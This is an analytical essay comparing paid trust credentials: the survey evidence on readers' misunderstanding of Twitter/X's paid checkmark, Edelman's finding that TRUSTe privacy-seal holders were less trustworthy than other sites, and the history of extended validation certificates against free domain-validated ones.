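When asked what Twitter's gold checkmark for businesses meant, 80% of respondents said they didn't know and only 9% answered correctly. For the grey checkmark for governments, the figures were 87% and 5%. Xiao and colleagues count everyone who didn't answer correctly as misunderstanding the marks, but a reader who admits to not knowing is probably in less danger than one who is confidently wrong. Some people guessed that gold and grey were paid tiers. They were wrong in January, but Twitter later began selling the gold mark.

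The paper's abstract suggests that older people and those with weaker digital skills may be modestly more likely to misunderstand Twitter's badge, but its data give this little support. The share who believed that Twitter checked identity was 48% in the quarter of respondents with the weakest digital skills and 47% in the quarter with the strongest, and neither age nor skill had a statistically significant effect. People who could name Musk as Twitter's leader understood the badge no better, although a sample of 299 is too small to rule out sizeable differences.

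Another weakness of the survey is that 88% of respondents failed a question meant to catch inattentive people. The researchers concluded that the question was confusing, because these respondents' written answers made sense. They also found that failing it had little relation to what people believed about Twitter.

When the researchers described the new requirements without naming Twitter, 56% of respondents called them insufficient and 33% called them sufficient. Of the 168 who objected, 110 complained that nobody confirmed the holder's identity, while only 20 said verification shouldn't be for sale.

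### Whether readers caught up

For *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta* (2024), Powers, Gravel and colleagues surveyed 1,600 Americans in 2023, after Facebook had also begun charging for its badge. They asked some participants what an account had to do to get verified on Twitter and asked the rest the same question about Facebook. In the Twitter group, 56.0% mentioned payment and 25.1% said that Twitter confirmed identity.

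The second figure is less than half the 52% in the January survey. Powers and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people had learned, but warn that the surveys aren't directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues had offered a list of answers, while Powers and colleagues offered a blank box. In the January survey, switching from a blank box to a list raised the share who associated verification in general with identity from 61% to 87%, so the different format could explain much of the apparent improvement. The blank box should also have lowered the share who mentioned payment, but that share stayed almost the same, so knowledge of the fee probably did spread.

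In a third survey, in October 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans what X's checkmark meant. The survey was for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. According to NewsGuard's *Most Americans Put Misplaced Trust in X's Blue-Check Verification System* (2023), 60% of X users did not know that the checkmark essentially meant the holder was paying. A quarter of respondents thought it meant that the account was authentic, and 16% that it was more credible. The survey included 670 X users, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds Most X Users Don't Know Blue Verification Marks Are Paid*. Respondents could choose only one meaning, so those who knew about the fee but also thought X checked identity could report only one of those beliefs.

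These surveys show that many readers still misunderstood the badge almost a year after the relaunch. They can't show how quickly people learned what it meant, because each asked a different question. Software can be out of date too. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) warns that programs trained on pre-2022 data would rely too heavily on verified status.

NewsGuard also examined 250 widely shared posts that promoted false or unsubstantiated claims in the first week of the Israel-Hamas war, and found that badged accounts had posted 74% of them. That figure alone doesn't show that badge holders were less truthful than other people, or that the 16% who took the badge as a sign of credibility were mistaken. X was promoting its subscribers' posts, so badged accounts may also have posted most of the popular accurate posts.

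### What readers did with their knowledge

A reader may know the rules for a badge and still not think of them when looking at a post. Powers and colleagues tested this before they asked participants about the rules. They showed each participant two contradictory posts, only one with a badge. In one version, two accounts claimed to be the same fictional police department. One warned of a bomb threat at a shopping plaza, and the other called the reports false. In the other version, two fictional doctors disagreed about whether coffee was linked to a disease. The researchers randomized which post had the badge and whether the posts appeared in Twitter's or Facebook's design, then asked participants which post was correct.

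43.9% of participants favoured the post with the badge and 24.1% the one without, while the rest thought either could be right. The badge was placed at random, so the two shares should have been about equal if nobody had relied on it. The badge therefore seems to have mattered more here than in the 2018 experiment, where participants saw only one tweet. That makes sense, because a badge is more useful for choosing between two accounts that claim to be the same police department than for judging a single restaurant review.

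Nearly the same share of participants favoured the badged post in the Facebook group (44.0%) as in the Twitter group (43.8%). Yet 54.2% of the Facebook group said that the platform confirmed identity, more than twice the share in the Twitter group. If participants had applied what they knew, they should have trusted the badge more on Facebook. Powers and colleagues conclude that users don't consider differences between the badges' rules unless something reminds them.

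Next, each participant read one of eight hypothetical policies for the badge. Each policy required either government identification or just a phone number or email address, admitted either anyone or only notable people, and was either free or required a monthly subscription. Participants then judged the same two posts again, assuming the platform used this policy, and said whether the policy was an acceptable way to verify identity.

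| Policies compared | Favoured the badged post | Odds ratio | Found the policy acceptable | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID / phone or email | 78.0% / 72.0% | 1.30 | 60.0% / 46.9% | 1.80 |
| Notable people only / anyone | 80.8% / 69.3% | 1.80 | 58.5% / 48.4% | 1.57 |
| Free / paid | 76.8% / 73.2% | not significant | 64.0% / 43.1% | 2.53 |

An odds ratio of 1.30 means that the odds of a more favourable answer were 30% higher under the first policy than under the second. Participants disliked the fee more than anything else about the policies. Some objected to it as unfair, and one wrote, "Money shouldn’t be a barrier to doing public good." But the fee had no statistically significant effect on which post participants believed.

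Powers and colleagues say that payment did not affect credibility judgements, but this claim is slightly too strong. About 800 people saw each kind of policy, so the 3.6-point difference has a margin of error of roughly four points. The fee may have had no effect, or it may have reduced trust in the badge by as much as the identity check increased it.

The result also concerns only how readers judge a policy. A fee does most of its harm by changing who applies, and participants could have considered that only if they worked out for themselves that fraudsters would buy the badge. Readers who ignore the fee will rarely be wrong about who the holder is if a strict identity check remains, but the fee should matter more without that check, because it then largely determines who holds the badge. The published figures average over both cases, so they don't show whether participants saw the difference.

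Mentioning verification had a much larger effect than any feature of the policies. Before the researchers raised the subject, 44% of participants favoured the badged post. Afterwards about 75% did, as did 72% of those whose policy required only a phone number or email address. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But Powers and colleagues warn that fraudsters might get a similar effect by drawing attention to their own badges.

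Explaining what a badge means may not stop readers from misreading it. *Virtual lab coats* reports two experiments with posts whose authors had verified credentials. After the researchers explained how to interpret the marks, participants confused the authenticity of a source with the credibility of its message. They also found people with verified credentials more credible, even when those credentials were unrelated to the subject.

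### Meta Verified, a fee with the check kept

Facebook and Instagram used to give free badges to notable people who proved their identity. On 20 February 2023 Meta announced Meta Verified, a subscription that opened the badge to everyone but still required government identification. Powers and colleagues note that Twitter asked only for a phone number.

Readers were less aware of Facebook's fee than of Twitter's. Only 10.4% of the Facebook group in the survey mentioned payment, and 19.3% still thought the badge was for notable people. But the most common belief, that Facebook confirmed identity, was still true. An outdated belief does less harm when the issuer has kept the part of the credential that readers rely on. The outdated belief about notability still did some harm, because participants trusted a badge more when only notable people could get it.

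Meta's example shows that a platform can charge for a badge and still keep the check behind it. The fee's own effect is unclear because Meta dropped the notability requirement at the same time. So few readers knew about the fee that the hypothetical policies are better evidence of how readers respond to one. The survey also did not compare the share of impostors among badge holders before and after the fee, which would be needed to learn how it changed the mix of holders. Like a success fee, a subscription gives Meta a reason to be lenient.

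A check at enrolment has limits. Union Press' newsletter *The blue tick* reports second-hand that an investigation traced 67,000 fraudulent advertisements, which ran on Facebook and Instagram in Europe in the first three months of 2026, to 170 accounts with blue checks. Most of the accounts were hijacked profiles or impersonated athletes and actors. Union Press concludes that a trust signal stops being a signal once it has a price. The impersonators suggest that Meta's check failed or that they got around it. But a thief who takes over a verified profile gets its badge whether or not the owner paid, and Xiao and colleagues explicitly exclude such takeovers from the risks that verification addresses.

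### How far the evidence reaches

The 2023 surveys cover only Americans, at a time when Musk's changes were constantly in the US news. Readers elsewhere may have heard less about them. People who take surveys on Prolific tend to know more about the internet than the general public, so the January survey may understate the confusion. But many readers may have learned about the fee since then. The surveys show that beliefs lagged behind the changes in the first year, but not what share of X's users misunderstand the badge now.

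The question still matters because X's ranking model takes verification into account, though with an unknown weight, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

*User ID verification* (2025), a newer trial by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that a badge made little difference to how people engaged with general content but made them more likely to follow accounts that posted about politics. Fewer than half of the participants noticed the badge. As in the American experiments, the badge usually had little effect on most people.

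### The readers a fraudster needs

The 2018 experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call small. It would have missed an effect on one reader in a thousand, but an effect that rare could still make a fraud profitable, because a fraudster needs only a few victims.

Suppose 10,000 people see a fake customer-service account with an $8 badge. For every thousand who wrongly believe the platform checked the account's identity, the badge persuades one more person to hand over $200. If 52% of readers believe this, the badge brings the fraudster $1,040, and if 25% do, it brings $500. The fraudster loses money on the badge only if fewer than 0.4% believe it.

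An honest shop that makes $5 from each new customer gets much less from the same badge. It gains $26 when 52% of readers believe in the check and $12.50 when 25% do, and it stops buying the badge once the share falls below 16%. One respondent to Xiao and colleagues' survey wrote that a paid badge "means the person is a sucker". If informed readers took a paid badge as a bad sign, the shop would stop buying sooner.

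The fraudster doesn't need to know which readers are misinformed, because those readers identify themselves by replying. Many people also want to use verification to avoid fraud. Babbs, writing for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, cites a 2023 Ofcom finding that the most popular measure platforms could take against scams was a warning that a message came from an unverified source. If fraudsters can buy verification, such a warning would make their messages look safer by comparison.

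Teaching readers what a badge means protects those who learn, but it can also drive away honest buyers before dishonest ones. In the example, when between 0.4% and 16% of readers still believe that badge holders have been checked, the honest shop has stopped buying the badge but the fraudster has not.

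## TRUSTe privacy seals: certified websites that were worse than average

Benjamin Edelman counted how many holders of an older credential were dishonest, which the researchers who studied Twitter's subscribers did not do. The credential was a privacy seal that an American organisation called TRUSTe sold to websites. It was a quality credential because it concerned how a site treated its visitors' data. Unlike Twitter, TRUSTe examined its applicants, so its history shows what can go wrong when an issuer charges a fee and also checks applicants.

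### What a website bought

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped found TRUSTe as a non-profit corporation in 1997. According to Edelman, its corporate backers wanted to avoid privacy rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Microsoft, eBay and hundreds of obscure sites displayed TRUSTe's seal.

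In 2007, applicants for a TRUSTe seal filled in a self-assessment form, and a TRUSTe representative then reviewed the site and suggested revisions, according to TRUSTe's *Begin Building Trust Now* (2007). TRUSTe also promised to monitor members and help settle complaints. Members had to disclose what personal information they collected and how they used it, but TRUSTe didn't limit how much email members sent or what software they offered for download. Some of its rules repeated obligations that sites already had, such as the federal requirement to let people unsubscribe from emails.

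TRUSTe's fees rose with the applicant's revenue. They ranged from $249 to $4,999 in its early years, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Becomes TRUSTe Sponsor and Licensee*, and from $500 to $25,000 by 2008, according to Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008). Under TRUSTe's licence agreement (2000), applicants sent the fee with their paperwork and got it back if TRUSTe rejected them. This was in practice a success fee, because TRUSTe earned nothing from applicants it rejected.

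TRUSTe's check was thin compared with a proper audit, but other issuers checked even less. Galexia lists a seal that came with a $49 website kit and involved no checks. Dark Reading's *FTC alleges that ControlScan offered 'little or no verification'* reports that the FTC accused another company, ControlScan, of handing out security and privacy seals with "little or no verification".

### Half a million websites

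Edelman circulated his study in 2006, presented it at a conference in 2009 and published a journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, in 2011. A large American internet provider supplied a list of about 529,000 popular websites, and he checked which ones held a seal. He then compared the sites' ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on.

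SiteAdvisor used software to test how sites behaved. It entered a different email address in each site's forms and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. It ran other tests for scams, excessive pop-up advertisements and links to bad sites.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with those of BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau. The Bureau is an American network of business associations that handles consumer complaints.

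| Group of sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Of the 924 TRUSTe members, 50 failed SiteAdvisor's tests. About 23 would have failed if their failure rate had matched that of other sites.

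The counts supply everything the belief formula needs. Of all the sites, 97.5% were trustworthy. TRUSTe's seal was on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A reader who saw the seal should therefore have believed the site to be trustworthy with probability

(0.975 × 0.0017) / (0.975 × 0.0017 + 0.025 × 0.0038) ≈ 0.946.

So the seal should have lowered a reader's confidence that a site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%, because the risk of a bad site rose from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 18. A missing seal should barely have changed that confidence, because few sites of either kind had one.

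### Could something else explain the gap?

Edelman tested whether differences unrelated to honesty could explain why TRUSTe-certified sites were less trustworthy than others. He used probit regressions, which estimate how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. The coefficient for holding a TRUSTe seal was −0.356 without controls, where a negative number means less trustworthy. It was −0.302 after he controlled for a site's popularity, and −0.276 after he also controlled for its domain ending, such as .com or .org. All three were significant at the 0.1% level.

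A more serious worry is that members tended to run complex sites, where SiteAdvisor could find more problems. A page of plain text can't send spam or install spyware. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that had email sign-up forms or downloads. The coefficient shrank to −0.187 but was still significant at the 5% level. It implies that roughly 7% of complex sites with the seal were untrustworthy, against 5% of those without it. Complexity seems to account for part of the gap, and the abstract's claim that sites with the seal were "more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy" overstates the difference between similar sites.

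Edelman also used old membership lists to see how the mix of seal holders had changed. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is apparently below 5.4% because it covers the whole membership, including less popular sites. Membership hardly grew between 2000 and 2006, so the deterioration came from a change in which sites belonged. This fits his account of an issuer that builds a good reputation with its first members and then certifies worse ones, which benefit from that reputation.

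The history is weaker evidence than the main comparison because Edelman had no ratings from earlier years and judged every past member by its conduct in 2006. A fraudulent site that held a seal in 1999 but had since closed would not have counted as untrustworthy, which could make the early membership look better than it was.

### BBBOnline's stricter check

BBBOnline also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year, so a lack of fees can't explain its better record. Edelman credits the way it examined applicants. They had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and their privacy policies had to meet about three dozen rules. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

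That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. At the average rate, about 7 of BBBOnline's 287 members would have been untrustworthy, and the difference between that and the 3 found could easily be luck. None of Edelman's regressions found a statistically significant advantage for BBBOnline. Among complex sites, his published table gives its seal a negative coefficient, although he writes that the good result holds there too. The minus sign may be a misprint. The data show no clear sign of adverse selection for BBBOnline's seal, but they don't establish that it identified better sites.

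Strictness also hurt BBBOnline commercially. Its privacy programme had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and BBBOnline closed it in July 2008. TRUSTe, which had several times as many members, became a for-profit company the same month. The Better Business Bureau's separate "reliability" seal had tens of thousands of members, but Edelman found that they received less scrutiny and were less trustworthy than the privacy programme's members.

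### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study that September. It wrote that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also considered SiteAdvisor's ratings a poor measure of privacy.

TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate does not rebut the finding, because the seal's value depends on which sites remain after the rejections. If that rate applied to the 924 members in Edelman's sample, about 1,050 sites applied and TRUSTe rejected 126. Between 4.8% and 17% of the applicants would then have been untrustworthy, depending on how many of the rejected sites were. Even the low end, which assumes that every rejected site was trustworthy, is well above the 2.5% among other popular sites, so the sites seeking the seal would have been worse than average. TRUSTe may have filtered them quite well and still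 certified a bad group. It would have had to reject about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy members as well to bring their share down to 2.5% and make the seal merely uninformative.

A seal programme can improve its members without helping visitors identify good sites. Carolyn Hodge, TRUSTe's marketing director, made roughly this argument in a comment beneath the reply. She saw Edelman's job as weeding out bad actors and TRUSTe's as getting companies to change. If TRUSTe's mandatory changes did make bad sites better, they did some good that Edelman's comparison cannot detect. But Edelman objected that TRUSTe didn't report what the changes were, even in general terms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a site had stopped selling data or just reworded its policy. And even if a site has improved, a visitor deciding whether to trust it cares about how it behaves now.

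TRUSTe also objected that two of the four members Edelman had singled out, Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah, had left the programme. Direct Revenue's advertising software was known to install itself without consent. Maxmoolah's privacy policy let it share email addresses with third parties, and an address that a tester gave it received 485 emails a week from many different senders. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held its seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that both had behaved badly throughout.

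TRUSTe said a third site, FunWebProducts, had never held a seal and was on the membership list because of a database error. Edelman found six other nearly identical sites from the same company on the list. Even if all seven were listed by mistake and all were among his 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would leave 4.7% of members untrustworthy, nearly twice the rate among other sites.

According to Edelman, TRUSTe's published reports show that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Yet TRUSTe cited its complaints system as evidence of enforcement and wrote that complaints had led to "severe sanctions".

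### Spam and spyware against privacy policies

TRUSTe's best objection was that its seal covered a site's privacy policy, while SiteAdvisor mostly tested for spam and harmful downloads. A site that told visitors it would pass their email addresses to dozens of advertisers, and then did so, could satisfy TRUSTe but fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman's results therefore do not show that TRUSTe's members broke its rules.

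Edelman acknowledged the mismatch. He defended his measure by arguing that visitors treated such seals as general signs of good business practice, and that SiteAdvisor tested for things they cared about. This justifies using the measure to judge whether the seal should have made visitors trust a site more. But if a privacy seal truthfully describes a site's privacy policy and visitors take it as a guarantee against spam, part of the blame is theirs for misreading it, much as readers would have misread Twitter's old checkmark if they took it as proof of honesty. However, TRUSTe encouraged the broad reading by promoting its seal to businesses as a way to build trust and increase registrations.

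Evidence about privacy itself is mixed. Edelman cites a 2002 study by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that policies at certified sites permitted more invasive data collection than policies elsewhere. A study by Karim Jamal and colleagues found that certified sites tended to do what their seals promised, but it covered only 34 well-known sites.

After complaints in 2004, TRUSTe investigated and cleared Gratis Internet, which offered free iPods to people who signed up for promotions. New York's attorney general later accused Gratis of selling the personal details of 7.2 million people in violation of its own privacy policy. TRUSTe had expelled the company by the time of the lawsuit, and Gratis maintained its innocence, according to Datamation.

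### The missing annual reviews

TRUSTe's published rules required every member to undergo an annual review. TRUSTe used these reviews to check for new uses of personal data, changes of owner and changes of business model, any of which could mean that a site no longer deserved its seal. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe failed to carry out more than 1,000 of these reviews. Three of the agency's five commissioners, Ramirez, Brill and McSweeny (2014), called annual recertification "a cornerstone of the service TRUSTe provides".

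According to TRUSTe (2014), the missed reviews made up less than 10% of those due and belonged to clients with multi-year contracts. *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) quotes TRUSTe's chief executive as saying that it had reviewed "the vast majority" of these clients every other year. An application checklist from TRUSTe (2007) offered two years' membership for twice the annual fee. A client on such a contract could pay for two years and be reviewed once, while its visitors saw the same seal as on a site that TRUSTe had just checked. When TRUSTe skipped a review, it saved work and kept the money it had already received, and visitors had no easy way to notice.

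TRUSTe settled in November 2014 without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required it to pay $200,000 and barred it from misrepresenting how, or how often, it reviews companies. The payment was 4% of the $5 million annual revenue that Galexia reported for TRUSTe in 2008. A coalition of consumer and child health groups thought the settlement was too lenient, according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Consumer, Privacy, Child Health Groups Challenge Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Settlement*.

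The FTC did not establish whether the unreviewed sites had misused anyone's data, so its case does not confirm Edelman's finding. Adverse selection, which concerns who obtains a credential, is also a separate failure from lapsed reviews, which let holders keep a credential after they stop meeting the standard.

The FTC also charged that some clients' privacy policies described TRUSTe as an "independent, non-profit organization" for up to five years after it became a for-profit company. That was misleading, but non-profit status had given readers little protection, since TRUSTe was still a non-profit when Edelman did his study and when it began missing reviews.

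In 2017 TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle allegations by New York's attorney general that it had not adequately checked whether children's sites, including Hasbro.com and Roblox.com, let outside companies track their visitors, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*. Unlike SiteAdvisor's spam tests, the allegations concerned privacy, which TRUSTe claimed to certify.

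TRUSTe's business now operates as TrustArc, which still sells seals under the TRUSTe name. In March 2024 it added one for AI, the "Responsible AI Certification", which covers how companies govern AI and the data it uses (TrustArc, 2024). TrustArc assesses applicants and advises them on fixing any gaps, and those that pass get the seal and a letter of attestation. TrustArc says in *Responsible AI Certification* that the service includes an annual review.

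## Extended validation certificates: a paid identity check that browsers stopped displaying

TRUSTe sold websites a mark of good conduct, while other issuers sell them certificates of identity. Extended validation certificates involve the most thorough checks, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing them beside the web address. Buyers paid more for them because issuers checked more, so a missing check doesn't explain what went wrong.

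### What a website certificate proves

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to paypal.com, it needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to that domain. The site sends a certificate, a small file that links the domain to a cryptographic key and is signed by an issuer called a certificate authority. The browser checks the signature against a list of issuers it trusts and makes the site prove it holds the matching secret key. If either check fails, the browser shows a warning page.

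For a domain-validated certificate, the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It can send the applicant a random code and then look for that code at an agreed address on the site. The issuer Let's Encrypt says the certificate indicates "nothing else about a site’s content or who runs it" (quoted in Ross, 2017, *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*).

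Extended validation (EV), introduced in 2007, also links the domain to a legal entity. For *Extended Validation in the Dark Web*, Maimon, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked eleven leading issuers how they verified companies. Issuers looked the company up in official records and checked that it was operating. They then confirmed its address, telephone number and ownership of the domain, and called the person who had placed the order. The process took days or weeks. Packt lists 2019 prices of $299 to $995 a year, though some issuers charged less.

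In return, browsers displayed the company's name next to the web address, often in green. EV is an identity credential, but it was also supposed to help against phishing, in which a fraudster copies a site to steal passwords or card numbers. Customers used to seeing their bank's name would notice that a copy lacked it. This works only if the name points to a single company and customers notice when it is missing.

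### A second Stripe, Inc

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments company of that name is a Delaware corporation. Each American state runs its own company register, as *Final part of phishing with EV* explains, so a Delaware company has no exclusive right to its name in Kentucky. The issuer Comodo then issued Carroll an EV certificate. He paid $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and spent less than an hour on the process, according to *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018). He had the certificate about 48 hours after incorporating.

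Apple's Safari browser made the problem worse because it showed the company name in place of the web address. An attacker with Carroll's certificate would not have needed a convincing domain, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Extended Validation is Broken*.

Comodo had followed the rules. DigiCert (2018), a rival issuer, agreed that Carroll was entitled to his certificate. When another issuer certified the same Kentucky company in April 2018, Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list, and Ryan Sleevi, a Chrome engineer, replied that the certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines. The certificate was also accurate, since a company called Stripe, Inc did control the site. An EV certificate includes the state of incorporation and a registration number, which would have distinguished the two companies, but browsers displayed at most the name and country.

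A company's name can mislead users even when no other company shares it. Browsers showed the personal finance site mint.com under the name of its owner, Intuit Inc., which many of its customers may not have recognised. Another researcher obtained a certificate for a company he had named "Identity Verified".

Comodo CA (2018) revoked Carroll's certificate at least four months after issuing it, because an employee judged it deceptive. Senior managers then decided this was an error and apologised, since Carroll's site explained the experiment and he had not tried to deceive anyone. Comodo's final decision therefore depended on Carroll's behaviour, which EV does not examine.

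In other cases the check itself was weak. Carroll (2018), in *Concerns with Dun & Bradstreet as a QIIS*, describes asking a business database to change his company's address to one in Ohio that did not exist. The database accepted the change within days, and he says issuers used it for most American EV applications. Maimon and colleagues bought three valid EV certificates for fictional companies from sellers on illegal online markets. The sellers used forged papers to obtain genuine incorporation documents, and their asking prices ranged from $1,000 for a shop's certificate to $15,000 for a financial company's. Another seller disappeared after taking the researchers' money and delivering only a domain-validated certificate.

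### Whether users noticed the name

Google's Chrome team tested whether showing the company name changed what users did. For two weeks in January 2019, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (*The Web's Identity Crisis*, 2019) hid the name from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. The sites were genuine, but the first group saw what a perfect copy without an EV certificate would have shown them. If they relied on the name, they should have become more reluctant to enter their details.

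| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card details used when the browser offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits on which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The name was on the button that opens the panel, so it may have attracted accidental or curious clicks. Few of the people who opened the panel did anything there. When the name was hidden, the 95% confidence interval for the change in form submissions was from 0.30 fewer to 0.37 more per 100 visits. That rules out a large average effect, but a few careful users in every thousand could still have behaved differently.

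The researchers also looked separately at the 20 most visited EV sites. On one of them, users who couldn't see the name made 14.3 visits on average, compared with 18.6 for users who could. The difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but the researchers could not adjust the visit counts for how much each group browsed overall.

The experiment did not test a fake site with a visibly wrong address, where a missing name might prompt someone to look more closely. It also could not show how people react to a misleading name, so the team surveyed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain about a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some saw the correct country code beside the company's name, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. All the groups felt about equally comfortable logging in. At most 8% of any group mentioned that the code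 looked odd, and one American who noticed it wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

O'Brien (2019) announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* on 8 August 2019 that Chrome 77 would move the name into the information panel. Four days later, Hofmann and Thayer (2019) announced a similar change for Firefox 70 in *Intent to Ship*. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* gives the planned release dates as 10 September for Chrome and 22 October for Firefox. Apple had already removed the name from Safari in 2018.

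Google's reasons included the lack of evidence that the name protected anyone, the space it took up and the confusing company names. Hofmann and Thayer added that they had seen no fix in the 18 months since researchers showed that different companies could have the same name. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, conceded that no single study proved the display completely ineffective or beyond repair. But moving the name to the panel meant that users would rarely see it, because users in the experiment who weren't shown the name opened the panel on only one in 5,000 visits to EV pages.

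### The issuers' objections

*Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019) argues against removing the EV display. It was published by the PKI Consortium, an industry group of certificate issuers then called the CA Security Council. It cites research from Aachen University that found EV certificates on 7% of honest sites with certificates but only 0.4% of phishing sites. That is a likelihood ratio of 17.5, compared with about 0.45 for TRUSTe's seal. If those figures held generally, an EV certificate would be good evidence that a site was not a phishing site, even though the rules did not guarantee this.

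The Aachen researchers, Drury and Meyer (2019), concluded more cautiously in *Certified Phishing* that a certificate's content is generally not enough to distinguish phishing sites from honest ones. Both statements can be true, because 93% of the honest sites had no EV certificate either.

The ratio also depends on which honest sites one counts. *Can a TLS Certificate Be Phishy?* (Hageman, Kidmose and colleagues, 2021) sampled 10,000 phishing domains, 10,000 popular domains and 10,000 little-visited domains with no record of phishing. The table gives the average share of each group's certificates that were EV or came from Let's Encrypt, weighted by how long each certificate was valid.

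| Certificate | Phishing | Popular | Little-visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended validation | 0.11% | 4.03% | 0.14% |
| Let's Encrypt | 46.2% | 15.7% | 61.5% |

The likelihood ratio for EV is about 37 if the honest sites are popular but only 1.3 if they are obscure. Much of the gap that the issuers cite may therefore exist because large organisations buy EV certificates and phishers are not large organisations. Customers most need help with small, unfamiliar sites, where EV was least informative. The lower ratio may understate EV's value, because only 16 phishing domains had EV certificates and a security service flagged just two of those as malicious. Hageman and colleagues themselves considered EV a meaningful mark of trustworthiness.

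Issuers have also cited *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (Saltaformaggio and Konte, 2019), a study of 2.6 million EV domains. It linked 382 of them, or about 0.015%, to malware, blacklists or cybercriminals, although it concludes that the rate is below 0.013%. One of the 382 belonged to the Bank of Montreal, which was apparently a victim. The study didn't compare EV sites with domain-validated ones, so it can't show that EV sites were safer.

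Even if phishers rarely used EV, they might have used it more once customers began to rely on it. The PKI Consortium replied that a phisher could use an EV certificate for only one campaign, because the issuer would revoke it and refuse that company another. Issuers were also setting up a shared list of offending companies. But a fraudster can register a new company, and $200 taken from a single victim would cover what Carroll spent. A free domain-validated certificate produced the same padlock icon within minutes, so phishers had little reason to pay for a name that hardly anyone read. That may explain EV's good record as much as the issuers' checks do.

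The Consortium also argued that some users look at the name, especially when something seems suspicious, and that the certificate gives the police a company to pursue. The first point is compatible with the Chrome experiment. The second is a reason to keep EV certificates but not to display them prominently, since investigators can still read the details. The Consortium proposed a green lock for sites with a confirmed identity and a black one for the rest, with the company name shown after a click. Carroll's company would have received the same green lock as the real Stripe under this design.

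Both sides had interests in the outcome. The issuers sold EV certificates, while Google and Mozilla helped fund Let's Encrypt, which gave certificates away.

### A free certificate with a narrower claim

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began giving out domain-validated certificates in 2015 through a fully automated process. By late 2025 it served more than 700 million websites, according to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). Over those ten years, the encrypted share of page visits rose from 39% worldwide to more than 95% in many regions.

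Phishers obtained certificates too. By mid-January 2017, Let's Encrypt had issued 709 certificates for addresses containing "Paypal", according to text/plain's *Certified Malice* (2017). Netcraft's *Let's Encrypt and Comodo issue thousands of certificates for phishing* reports that Let's Encrypt issued 61% of the certificates on one large group of phishing sites in the first quarter of that year. Some people took the padlock to mean that a site was safe, much as others misread social media badges.

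But those certificates were accurate. The phishers controlled the domains they had registered, and they did not get a certificate for paypal.com. Two companies can share the name Stripe, Inc, but a domain has only one registered holder at a time. Software can test whether an applicant controls a domain by looking for the random code. Applicants who control the domain nearly always pass, and others nearly always fail. A $100 fee would not change either rate much. Because Let's Encrypt charges nothing, it also has no financial reason to issue a certificate to an applicant who fails the test.

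The browser compares the certificate with the domain on every secure connection and warns the user if they don't match, so the protection doesn't depend on anybody noticing a missing name. A website can check a signed request from an AI agent in much the same way.

Automated checks are also easy to repeat. TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews, whereas Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says its certificates usually last 90 days, with a six-day option. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028. It now reuses a successful check of domain control for up to 30 days, and will cut that to seven hours by 2028.

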